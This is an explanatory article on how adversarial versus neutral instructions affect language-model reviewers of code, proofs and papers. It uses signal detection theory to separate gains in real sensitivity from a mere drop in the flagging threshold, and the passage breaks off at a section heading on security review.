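# Adversarial instructions for language-model reviewers: defects found against false alarms

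## The two errors a reviewer can make, and how to tell suspicion from better judgment

Language models now check work as well as produce it. Software teams use them to review proposed changes to a program, and researchers use them to grade mathematical proofs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes machine refereeing of scientific papers as already running at production scale. A *reviewer* here is a language model that receives a piece of work and either lists the defects it finds or returns a verdict of accept or reject.

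*Neutral framing* instructs the reviewer to judge whether the work is correct, without favoring either answer. *Adversarial framing* tells the reviewer to attack the work, doubt it or try to break it, often by casting the model as a harsh critic or an opponent. Adversarial framing is meant to catch defects that a mildly instructed reviewer would let through, but it may also lead the reviewer to report faults in sound work. Both can happen with the same model, so one example of a bug caught under adversarial framing is little evidence that the framing improves reviews overall.

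### A function and its corrected twin

Take a short Python function that should add up the first n items of a list.

```python
def sum_first(values, n):
    """Return the sum of the first n items. n is between 0 and len(values)."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(n - 1):
        total += values[i]
    return total
```

Python's `range(n - 1)` counts from 0 to n − 2, so the loop has an off-by-one error and stops one item early. The corrected twin has `range(n)` in that line and is otherwise identical.

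Suppose a reviewer sees each version twice, once with the question "Does this function match its description?" and once with the order "You are a hostile reviewer. Find out how this function fails." Under the neutral question, it accepts both versions and so misses the bug. Under the adversarial order, it flags both. It reports that the loop in the broken version skips the nth item. This is a *grounded objection*, one that names a defect the work has. It also reports that the correct version drops the last item because `range(n)` stops short of n. This is false, since the indices from 0 to n − 1 are n indices in all, but many programmers would believe it. An objection that asserts a defect the work does not have is a *spurious objection*.

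The adversarial instruction would look better in a test on the broken version alone and worse in a test on the correct twin alone. Testing both versions shows that the reviewer never told them apart, because it flagged everything under the adversarial instruction and accepted everything under the other.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, use the same pairing on more than 700 programming tasks from three public collections. Each task has a correct and a buggy implementation with the same requirement text, so they can count both kinds of error for every model and prompt.

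### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A yes-or-no review of one item can end in four ways.

| | Reviewer flags the work | Reviewer accepts the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is defective** | Detection | Miss |
| **Work is sound** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

*Recall* is the share of defective items that the reviewer flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items that it flags. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how many defective items the pile contained. Together, the two rates are the reviewer's *operating point* under the given instructions.

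*Precision* is the share of all flags that are right, so it is calculated from the first column instead. It depends on the rows' relative sizes, and therefore on the *base rate*, the share of items under review that are defective. Suppose a test has 100 defective functions and a sound version of each, a base rate of one half. With a neutral instruction, the reviewer flags 70 of the defective functions and 20 of the sound ones. With an adversarial instruction, it flags 85 and 37.

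| Instruction | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.20 | 70 of 90 flags, 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.37 | 85 of 122 flags, 0.70 | 0.74 |

Both precision figures would fall in a pile with fewer defects, and with them the value of the 15 extra detections.

Recall alone is nearly worthless as a grade because a reviewer can reach 1.00 by flagging everything, and this does happen. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checking programs that language models write, uses the term "all-reject" for a checker that fails every test case, good or bad, and gives it zero credit on that task, as it would a constant answer.

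### Which error is the "false positive"?

Papers on reviewers differ on which outcome they call "positive". In medicine, a positive is the finding of a disease, so by analogy a reviewer's positive is a flag. Much work on code instead uses the word for a pass. Jin and Chen call it a false positive when the model accepts buggy code and a false negative when it rejects correct code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the automatic checkers that score a model's answers during training, likewise uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that is rewarded.

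Papers on proofs use "false positive" for two opposite errors. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, count the rejection of a correct proof as a false positive, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses the term the same way in its headings. But in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), the ten "false positives" are proofs with a missing step that an overly permissive verifier accepted. A sentence like "the strict prompt cut false positives" can therefore mean either that fewer correct proofs were rejected or that fewer flawed ones were accepted, so the reader has to check which error the paper counts.

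From here on, a positive is a flag, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on sound work, whatever term the cited paper uses.

A third usage is easier to overlook because it changes only the denominator. Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of a reviewer's flags on clean papers that are false. They divide by flags, whereas the definition above divides by sound items, so their figure is closer to one minus precision. This rate can rise even when the reviewer raises fewer false flags. When they gave GPT-5.5 a long structured instruction instead of a one-sentence one, its false flags on 15 machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

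### Evidence and a threshold

Recall and false alarms both went up with the adversarial instruction in the 200-function test, so the rates in the table don't directly show whether the reviewer got better at spotting bugs or only became readier to flag code. Signal detection theory provides a way to distinguish the two, under assumptions discussed later. Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory, and psychologists then took it up. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the arithmetic for any task that requires an observer to tell two types of stimulus apart. The lecture notes in NYU's *Signal Detection Theory* start with a radiologist looking for a tumor in a CT scan, and they separate the information the radiologist has from the criterion applied to it.

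In this model, reading an item gives the reviewer a single number that measures the evidence that the item is defective. Defective items mostly produce higher numbers than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some correct code looks odd and some buggy code looks correct. The numbers for each group form a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. We choose units so that the curve for sound items has its center at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The curve for defective items has its center further to the right, and the distance between the centers is the *sensitivity*, d′ (read "d prime").

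The reviewer flags an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold t. The false-positive rate F is then the part of the sound curve that lies above t, and recall H is the part of the defective curve above the same t. To get from these shares back to distances, one needs the function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For the sound curve this gives z(F) = −t. For the defective curve it gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

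d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves, t − d′/2. Written in terms of the two rates, it is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0, the reviewer misses defective items at the same rate as it flags sound ones. With a lower c, the reviewer needs less evidence to flag an item.

The terms "sensitivity" and "conservative" can be misleading here. In medicine "sensitivity" means recall, but in detection theory it means d′, and the two can move in opposite directions. A high criterion is called "conservative", but a reviewer that is conservative about asserting an error is lenient toward the work, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) point out in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*.

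### Fifteen points of recall from the criterion alone

For the neutral instruction, z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.20) = −0.842, so d′ = 1.37 and c = 0.16. For the adversarial instruction, z(0.85) = 1.036 and z(0.37) = −0.332, so d′ = 1.37 again and c = −0.35.

The curves have not moved, but the threshold has dropped from 0.84 to 0.33, so the reviewer now flags 15 more of the defective functions and 17 more of the sound ones. It is no better at telling them apart. With the same pair of curves, other thresholds would give a recall of 0.50 with a false-positive rate of 0.09, or a recall of 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 0.61. All these points lie on a single curve, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and an instruction that only changes the threshold moves the reviewer along it.

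An instruction that improves judgment puts the reviewer on a higher curve. The table compares the two original operating points with two other results that an adversarial instruction might have produced.

| Instruction and result | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial, criterion falls | 0.85 | 0.37 | 1.37 | −0.35 |
| Adversarial, sensitivity rises | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
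| Adversarial, both change | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.71 | −0.18 |

In the row where sensitivity rises, recall is higher and false alarms are lower than in the neutral row, which a shift in threshold alone can't achieve. Yet recall is only 8 points higher, so someone who ranked instructions by recall would prefer the row where recall rises more but judgment doesn't improve.

Accuracy is no better a guide. In the worked example it went from 0.75 to 0.74, as if the instruction had no effect. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case, in which models decided whether to call a software tool. Two models had balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on cases that needed the tool and accuracy on cases that didn't) of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples. Accuracy can also fall with no loss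 of sensitivity. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations. Longer accounts of how the recommender had supposedly checked its work lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70, but d′ held up and only the criterion shifted.

The question, then, is whether adversarial framing changes the reviewer's criterion, its sensitivity or both. Chen and colleagues note that low sensitivity calls for a more capable model, while a misplaced criterion calls for adjusting how much evidence the reviewer needs before it rejects. If adversarial framing only lowers the criterion, it just makes the reviewer stricter, and a harsh persona is one of several ways to do that.

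An adversarial instruction could change a reviewer's sensitivity as well as its criterion. A radiologist's eagerness to find a tumor doesn't change the scan, but a language model usually writes out some reasoning before its verdict, and the instruction affects that reasoning. An order to break the function might lead the reviewer to try n = 1 and see the loop return 0, which is evidence that a quick reading would not have produced. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found a similar complication with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. He expected temperature to shift only the criterion, but it also changed sensitivity. He attributes this failure of the analogy with human observers to the fact that the model produces the very answer whose evidence is being measured. An instruction could also lower sensitivity if it led the reviewer to spend its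 effort building a case against work it would otherwise have read correctly.

### How much a measured d′ can bear

Telling suspicion from better judgment requires both a false-positive rate and a matching recall. Mazaheri and Mazaheri first measured false alarms on mathematical solutions that people had marked correct, and found that the rate dropped when the model's context already held an earlier round of checking and repair. Because the drop could reflect either sharper judgment or reluctance to flag, they ran the same conditions on a second set of solutions with known errors. The criterion shifted in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the shift remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests, while no change in d′ did.

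They are careful not to conclude that d′ was unchanged. When the sound and the defective items are separate samples, the standard error of d′ is exactly twice that of c, because c has a factor of one half that d′ lacks. A change in sensitivity must therefore be twice as large as a change in criterion to be detected. In the 200-function example, with 100 defective and 100 sound items for each instruction and fresh items for the second instruction, a difference in d′ has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 95% level, while a difference in c needs to reach only about 0.27. The fall in criterion from 0.16 to −0.35 would be significant, but neither of the gains in sensitivity in the table above would be. "No significant change in d′" in a small test is therefore weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same, and routinely reading it as "no change" would bias the whole subject toward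 the view that harsh instructions only make reviewers more suspicious.

A reviewer that flags every defective item also poses a problem, because H is then 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flagged defective items and 1 to the total number of defective items before computing the rate. With this correction, perfect recall gives a z(H) of about 2.58 for 100 defective items and about 1.98 for 20. Because the result depends partly on the number of items, the exact value of d′ deserves little trust when recall is near 1.

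### What the model takes for granted

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width. But evidence from defective items could be more spread out than evidence from sound ones, which is plausible if some bugs are glaring and others nearly invisible. If the sound curve is 0.6 times as wide as the defective one, moving the neutral reviewer's threshold from the starting point of 0.70 recall and a 0.20 false-positive rate to a false-positive rate of 0.37 raises recall to only about 0.80. An adversarial reviewer at 0.85 and 0.37 would then be showing a real gain in judgment that the equal-width formula would miss.

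Cacioli tested three small open models on factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence, and estimated the ratio of widths from the slope of the ROC curve on z-axes. Equal widths would give a slope of 1, but his slopes range from 0.52 to 0.84. These numbers can't be applied directly to reviewers, because evidence about whether one's own answer is right differs from evidence about a defect in someone else's code. They are still a reason not to assume equal widths without checking.

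The remedy is a measure that allows for the ratio of widths, s:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

When s = 1, the measure reduces to d′. Cacioli's text applies s to z(H) instead, but in that form the measure would change when only the threshold moved. Estimating s requires several operating points from the same reviewer, not just one pair of rates. These can come, for instance, from a confidence rating with each verdict.

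The criterion also picks up any bias in the answers, such as a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues repeated their questions in reversed wordings, so that "No" meant what "Yes" had meant before, and found that for 4 of 16 models a preference for answering "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution. This bias can distort comparisons of framing. A neutral instruction often asks "Is this correct?", where "No" reports a defect, and an adversarial one "Is there a bug?", where "No" accepts the work. A model that favors "No" would then look stricter under the neutral wording even if tone had no effect. Dong and colleagues also warn that a criterion computed from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. A value of −0.35 need not mean the same strictness on a set of functions as on a set of proofs, so only comparisons on the same items are safe.

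Cacioli calls the mapping functional, not literal. The theory is a way to split performance into two parts, and it is worth using if that split is useful, even if the reviewer has no internal number for "evidence".

### Reviews with several objections

The other large assumption is that a review ends in one verdict, but many reviews do not. A referee report on a paper with three defects might raise five objections, two grounded and three spurious, and the table of outcomes has no cell for that.

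Counting any objection as a flag on the whole item can credit a reviewer for being right by accident. If the hostile reviewer flags the broken `sum_first` because it does not handle a negative n, which the function's description rules out, the item counts as a detection even though the reviewer has not found the bug. Chen and colleagues therefore also count "right-reason hits", rejections that name the requirement the recommendation actually violated. Naik and colleagues found that a strict prompt let almost no flawed proof through, but a verifier that declares most proofs incorrect would do that too, so they checked the verifier's stated error against an annotation of the real one. Item-level counting also fails when a reviewer is ordered to list at least five problems. That reviewer flags every sound item as well as every defective one, so its measured d′ is zero however good its best objections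 are.

Radiologists met this difficulty with scans that can show several lesions. *Free-response* analysis plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per scan. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* explains that this method is used because an ordinary ROC curve applies only to a yes-or-no decision on the whole case. *Extracolonic Findings* points out that the share of lesions found cannot exceed 1.0, while the number of false marks has no upper limit. The same is true of a reviewer's free-text report, which can identify only as many real defects as the work contains but can include any number of spurious objections.

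Free-text reviews also require someone to decide whether each objection is right, a problem that scans share only in part. The sound version in the twin example is indisputably sound, but a published paper may not be, so Zubeldia and colleagues had to judge each clear-cut flag on their supposedly clean papers as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous flags as false positives raises the reviewer's error rate even though the reviewer hasn't changed. For reviews of this kind, the useful figures are the share of known defects that at least one objection correctly names, the number of spurious objections per item, and the precision of the objections with the ambiguous ones counted separately.

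## Wording the instruction: tone, default verdict, presumed defect and target

In the hostile instruction from the `sum_first` example, "You are a hostile reviewer" set a tone, and "Find out how this function fails" implied that the function does fail. If the instruction changes the verdicts, nobody can tell which sentence was responsible. Adversarial prompts often combine more than two such changes, and the table separates seven of them.

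| Part of the instruction | Sample wording | What it gives the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tone or persona | "You are a harsh critic who is hard to impress." | A reason to say no |
| Default verdict | "Treat the function as wrong until you have convinced yourself that it is right." | A reason to say no in doubtful cases, and perhaps more checking |
| Presumed defect | "This function has a bug. Find it." | A reason to say no, and a reason to keep looking |
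| Cost of a miss | "This code runs the payroll, and a missed bug will underpay people." | A reason to say no |
| Goal | "List every way in which the function violates its description." | A different search |
| Named class of error | "Check whether each loop runs the right number of times." | A place to look |
| Required product | "Give an input for which the function returns the wrong result." | A test that an objection can fail |

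A persona contains no information about where bugs are. A model told to be a harsh critic (or an "Extreme Skeptic", in one prompt for checking mathematical proofs) may imitate a careful reader because it associates the two, but the persona itself doesn't include an instruction to read carefully.

The default verdict is the one the reviewer gives when it is unsure. If the default is "wrong until convinced" and the reviewer can't work out whether `range(n)` reaches the last item, it rejects the function. This default could also improve the review, because the reviewer has to argue that the function is correct before accepting it, but only if the model actually checks the function.

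Presuming a defect implies a base rate of 100%. That is true for the broken version of `sum_first`, where it may stop the reviewer from giving up early, but false for the corrected version, where the reviewer can obey only by reporting a bug that isn't there. Stating how harmful a miss would be has a similar effect. In signal detection theory, an ideal observer lowers its threshold for reporting a defect when the base rate is higher or misses are more harmful, but neither fact helps it tell the broken function from the corrected one.

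The goal stated in the instruction can change how a reviewer searches. "Does it comply?" and "Where does it violate the description?" are logically the same question, but a reviewer looking for compliance can match each phrase of the description to a line of code and stop there, while one looking for violations has to think of inputs that might break the function, such as n = 1. Researchers have tested both goal and consequence wording on security flaws.

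Naming a class of error directs the reviewer to particular lines, in this case the loop. It also implies that such an error is likely, so it can lower the reviewer's criterion.

Requiring the reviewer to supply an input that makes the code fail works differently, because the reviewer may be unable to find one. For the broken function, the list [5] with n = 1 is such an input. The corrected version has no such input, so anyone who runs the claimed counterexample will see that it is spurious. In contrast, a model can always write an explanation or a fix. Jin and Chen found that prompts demanding both made models misjudge correct code more often.

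### Harsh judges give lower scores

Most reports that harsh instructions work use scores as their evidence. Overton describes a typical case in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a blog post from the University of Idaho. Four models classified the sentiment of 400 texts, and one of them, the open model GPT-OSS, also served as the judge. It rated their explanations on a five-point scale for nine criteria, from fluency to factuality. It rated them very leniently, even though Overton had already asked for "very critical" evaluations in the prompt. Overton then added three lines that told the judge to act as an extremely harsh but fair evaluator, reminded it to respond as a harsh critic, and had it check at the end that it had been harsh enough.

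Average ratings fell for all four models, by about 0.15 to 0.25 points, and the individual ratings spread out more. In a note on the post, an editor interprets this as the judge drawing sharper distinctions and finding flaws it had overlooked. But Overton had no correct ratings to compare with, so we can't tell from the post whether the flaws were real.

Overton's study does contain one weak external check. Overton chose Command A because it was the best of the four models at the sentiment task, and Gemma 3 because it was poor at it. Under the harsh prompt, Command A's lead over Gemma 3, averaged over the nine criteria, grew only from 0.02 to 0.04 points. GPT-OSS, which Overton describes as high-performing, dropped from above Gemma 3 to below it. Most of that drop came from coherence, where its rating fell from 4.86 to 3.63. Overton remarks that the judge seems to overreact to the harsh prompt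 when it rates its own output. These results are little evidence that the harsh ratings were better, though they don't prove the ratings were worse, because a good classifier can write bad explanations.

In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues report a much larger fall in scores. They had three models review 400 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, half of them accepted and half rejected. The original prompt already told the model to act as a rigorous reviewer for a top conference. The negative version told it to recommend rejection and give a low overall score. On the ICLR papers, GPT-4o mini's average fell from 5.5 out of 10 to 4.0, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 4.5 to 3.1.

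Because the prompt dictated the verdict, this tests whether models follow instructions more than it tests the effect of tone. The scores also bunched together, the opposite of what Overton saw. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ICLR scores fell from 1.11 to 0.44. Even under the original prompt, the models did little to separate accepted from rejected papers. Their scores for the two groups did not differ significantly in 15 of 24 combinations of model, conference and year, whereas human scores differed in all eight combinations of conference and year.

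### Why a lower score is not a found defect

Suppose a model gives clean papers an average score of 5.8 and papers with a planted error an average of 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group. The averages are one standard deviation apart, so d′ is 1. If a harsh prompt takes 1.4 points off every paper, the averages become 4.4 and 3.6, and d′ is still 1.

With the original prompt, an editor who rejects every paper scoring below 5 would reject 50% of the flawed papers and 16% of the clean ones. With the harsh prompt, those figures rise to 96% and 77%. Keeping the original prompt and raising the cutoff to 6.4 would give the same rejection rates as the harsh prompt.

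A wider spread of scores doesn't show that the harsh prompt better separates papers with known defects from those without them either. If the prompt doubled every paper's distance from the average score, the gap between the groups would double, but so would the standard deviation within each group, and d′ would again be unchanged. Separation improves only if the gap grows relative to the spread within each group. A score can also drop while the list of objections stays the same, in which case the review contains no new findings.

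### Persona alone, with the task held fixed

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, come closer to isolating the effect of persona. They used small open models to judge whether a student model's answer to a mathematics, science or general-reasoning question was correct. For five judges, they added one of six personas to the prompt and kept the other settings constant, with 64,824 judgments in each configuration. They ran each judge with a limit of 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for a bare verdict, and again with a limit of 8,192 tokens for a verdict with reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these combinations.

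| Judge and token limit | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 10 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Phi-4, 10 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 10 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 10 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 8,192 | 83.7 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| Phi-4-mini, 8,192 | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The persona has little effect on the strongest judges. The strict persona improves accuracy in three of the ten combinations, and only Qwen3-4B's gain of 1.5 points is notable. Strictness can't explain that gain, because the lenient persona improved the same judge more. The large effects are losses, such as the 12 points Phi-4-mini lost under the strict persona when it was allowed to reason. Laddha and colleagues attribute this loss to the judge second-guessing correct answers.

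They suggest that reasoning gives a persona more text through which to influence the verdict. The range across personas widened for Phi-4-mini, from 1.1 points without reasoning to 11.7 with it, but narrowed for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

The experiment has three limits as a test of adversarial review. The judges saw a reference answer, so their task was closer to comparison than to finding a defect unaided. The strict persona also included an instruction to lower the score when uncertain, which set a default verdict as well as a tone. Finally, accuracy combines missed errors and false alarms in one figure. On a standard set of school mathematics questions, one student model solved 95% of the problems and the other 82%, so accuracy there mostly reflects how a judge treats right answers. A judge given the strict persona could catch more wrong answers on that set and still be less accurate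 overall.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri made an even smaller change. Before their main experiment, they added a single sentence to an otherwise identical request to check a mathematical solution, and measured false alarms. To encourage leniency, they told the model, without giving it a persona, that solutions of this kind rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers are criticized more for reporting a harmless "error" than for missing a real one. These claims about the base rate and the consequences of mistakes are the opposite of "there is a bug, and missing it would be serious."

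The effects varied widely between models. The leniency sentence cut false alarms by 13.9 percentage points on Ministral-3-14B and by 4.1 on Qwen3.6-27B. It cut them by 1.8 points on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which could be chance, but a strictness sentence raised that model's false alarms by 12.3 points. A neutral restatement alone raised them by 6.8. None of the three sentences had a clear effect on two Gemma models. This screening step covered only correct solutions, so it can't show whether the strictness sentence also helped Qwen3.6-35B-A3B catch more real errors.

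Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms under the ordinary instruction and judged 41 to be wrong. Eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one pointed to a probable mistake in the human label. In one case Ministral marked a multiplication as correct and then flagged its "unit isolation" as inconsistent. Only one person did the audit, and it did not cover flags added by a strict prompt. Still, if most of a model's false alarms are wrong at its normal threshold, there is little reason to expect the extra flags at a lower threshold to be fair points that a lenient reader would let pass.

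Longer instructions can make a judge stricter even without harsh language. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 combinations of model and prompt, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. Moving from the basic prompt to the longest one lowered the rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3% to 52.4%, with a decrease for 9 of 10 models. An experiment that compares a one-line neutral prompt with a page of adversarial instructions may therefore be measuring the effect of length. A fair comparison would use a neutral prompt with the same amount of detail.

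### Telling the reviewer what to look for

Changing the goal stated in the prompt can raise recall considerably. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models that can read text and figures reviewed manuscripts with 145 verified errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when given a natural request for a review and 22.2% when given a verification-oriented prompt. The gain could come from better checking or from more objections of every sort, because recall doesn't count false alarms.

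Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured both defects found and false alarms. Their material was step-by-step reasoning that leads from an image and a short description to a moral judgment. They had GPT-4V write sound chains of reasoning, which a second model and human annotators checked, and then damaged each chain in one of three ways. They removed a sentence on which the conclusion depended and smoothed over the gap (omission), rewrote a sentence to negate its main claim (contradiction), or added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supported (hallucination).

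Park and colleagues tried three prompts on the judge. The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three types and asked which of them, if any, was present. The omission-targeted prompt also told the judge to check whether a premise needed for the verdict was missing. The last column, d′ for omissions, is calculated from the rates they report.

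| Judge prompt | Clean chains flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught | d′ for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 |
| Omission-targeted | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 |

The list of error types raised the detection of omissions by 48 points with no additional false alarms, which a lower threshold for flagging errors can't do. The judge became better at telling incomplete reasoning from complete reasoning, and it also caught more of the other errors. An omission leaves no visible error in the text, so a judge that doesn't check for what is missing will pass over it. Repeated runs are a poor substitute for the list. When Park and colleagues ran the verifier five times on each chain, it caught only 42% of the omissions in at least one run.

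Aiming the prompt at omissions gave a much worse trade-off. For 100 chains with an omission and 100 clean ones, it would add 11 detections and 30 false alarms. Performance on other errors also fell, with d′ for contradictions dropping from about 2.9 to 0.9, below the generic prompt's 1.5. Park and colleagues suspect that the judge was over-applying the category it had been told to watch for. Naming a class of error had improved judgment at first, but putting more emphasis on one class mostly made the judge readier to report errors.

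The gain from the taxonomy prompt may not carry over to real reviews, because its list contained exactly the types of error that Park and colleagues had planted. A real reviewer's list will not match the work's defects so closely, and as they point out, the errors that most need catching are the ones nobody anticipated. The test may also have favored the taxonomy prompt, because they kept a damaged chain only if a model judge using the same taxonomy confirmed the intended error. This excluded omissions too subtle for that judge to detect. Some of the omissions may also have been steps that a reasonable reader would consider too obvious to state.

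A more structured instruction can also change the rate of false alarms. On astrophysics papers, the long instruction that Zubeldia and colleagues tried lowered the share of flags that were clearly false from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 but raised it from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude. The kind of error alleged mattered more than the instruction. Across the leading systems, 30% of the objections to mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% of those in machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general objections. An instruction to look for mathematical errors would therefore direct these reviewers toward the kind of objection that is least reliable.

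### What the critic attacks

An adversarial instruction also needs a target, which need not be the work itself. In *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024), an early demonstration of a devil's advocate in automatic evaluation, the target is a score. A Scorer rates a machine-written text, a Critic challenges the rating, and a Commander passes messages between them until the Critic has no more objections or the round limit is reached. A neutral Critic is prompted to consider whether the score is accurate, while the devil's advocate is told to "criticize the score as much as possible."

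They compared the final scores with human ratings of 1,600 news summaries. With GPT-4 as the model, the average rank correlation was 0.507 with the neutral Critic, 0.533 with a single judge and no critic, and 0.597 with the devil's advocate. The neutral Critic therefore didn't help, but the devil's advocate brought the scores closer to human judgment. The higher correlation is better evidence of this than a fall in average scores, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves a rank correlation unchanged.

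But the Critic was attacking the score, so it could argue for a higher or a lower one, whereas a critic attacking the summary would have had reason to defend a low score. In one example, human raters had given a summary 5 out of 5 for fluency, and the Scorer had given it 1 because of missing capitals and a stray space. The Scorer raised its score to 2 with the neutral Critic, and to 5 after the devil's advocate argued that the rating was overly harsh.

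The comparison doesn't isolate tone, either. The neutral prompt includes an explicit invitation to approve an acceptable score, which the printed devil's-advocate prompt lacks. A more combative Critic could therefore have produced more rounds of revision, which Kim and colleagues found generally helped, up to four. Lengthening the devil's-advocate prompt with orders to doubt assumptions and invent counterfactuals made almost no difference (0.601). The models date from 2023 and the ratings concern qualities such as coherence and relevance, so the result is weak evidence of how a current reviewer would handle a bug or a gap in a proof.

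Newer systems keep the role but usually add another agent to balance it. *MADRAG* (2026), which scores essays, has a Skeptic that must report weaknesses, supported by excerpts, and may not mention strengths or assign a score. An Advocate makes the opposite case, and a separate Judge decides. The one-sided instruction affects which evidence is collected, but the Judge sets the threshold for the verdict. *CourtEval* (2025) keeps the attack on the score but adds a Defender, which defends the score before the Grader decides again. In other systems, a second agent tries to show that each defect the reviewer reported isn't real.

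## Reviewing code for security flaws

It is natural to want a suspicious reviewer for security, because a missed flaw can let an attacker in. Security fixes also provide good test material, because a project's version history keeps the function from before and after a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit) was fixed. The two versions form a pair like the broken and corrected `sum_first`. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* to measure how much the words around a piece of code change a reviewer's verdict.

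### The same functions under different instructions

Eight models received identical code, and only the accompanying text varied. Five models were open and three were commercial (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The main test set was 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their 435 benign counterparts from PrimeVul, a collection built from real projects. Two further sets contained 1,242 vulnerable Java snippets and 970 vulnerable Python snippets but no benign code, so they measure only recall.

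The neutral instruction asked the model to identify whether the code was safe or vulnerable. The other instructions came in pairs, one reassuring and one alarming. One pair changed the goal, from "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines." Another pair changed the stated consequence, from recognizing safe code to prevent delays from false alarms to missing a vulnerability that can lead to a security breach. The remaining pairs described the code's author as distinguished or inexperienced, or stated that an earlier check had passed or failed the code.

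Most effects of wording were too large to be due to chance. Of 144 differences in recall, 133 were significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the functions where two wordings led to different verdicts. Shahriar and colleagues also ran seven of the models three times on a smaller set of 180 vulnerable and 180 benign functions, and 37 of 42 differences had confidence intervals that excluded zero.

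### Looking for violations

Compared with the neutral instruction, "identify potential violations" raised recall on the C and C++ functions by an average of 16.11 points, but it also raised the false-positive rate by an average of about 20 points. "Verify that the code follows" lowered recall by an average of 3.51 points. The difference in recall alone doesn't show that a reviewer who looks for violations searches better than one who checks for compliance, because the false-positive rate rose too. In the table, rates are in percent, and d′ is calculated from them.

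| Model | Neutral: recall / false positives | Neutral d′ | Violations: recall / false positives | Violations d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6 / 27.9 | 0.14 | 64.9 / 64.3 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.3 / 38.2 | 0.03 | 75.5 / 74.8 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.2 / 49.4 | 0.07 | 68.1 / 64.1 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 / 63.5 | 0.27 | 92.4 / 91.7 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6 / 83.1 | −0.06 | 92.2 / 96.3 | −0.37 |
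| GPT 5.2 | 90.1 / 86.0 | 0.21 | 94.2 / 93.3 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91.3 / 90.8 | 0.03 | 96.8 / 99.1 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 / 80.0 | 0.55 | 96.7 / 94.2 | 0.27 |

For seven of the eight models, the false-positive rate rose more than recall did, and d′ fell. Most of these falls are within sampling error, and LLaMA 4's last value deserves little weight because the model flagged nearly everything. Still, these results show no sign that looking for violations helped the models tell vulnerable functions from benign ones.

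### Warnings about misses and false alarms

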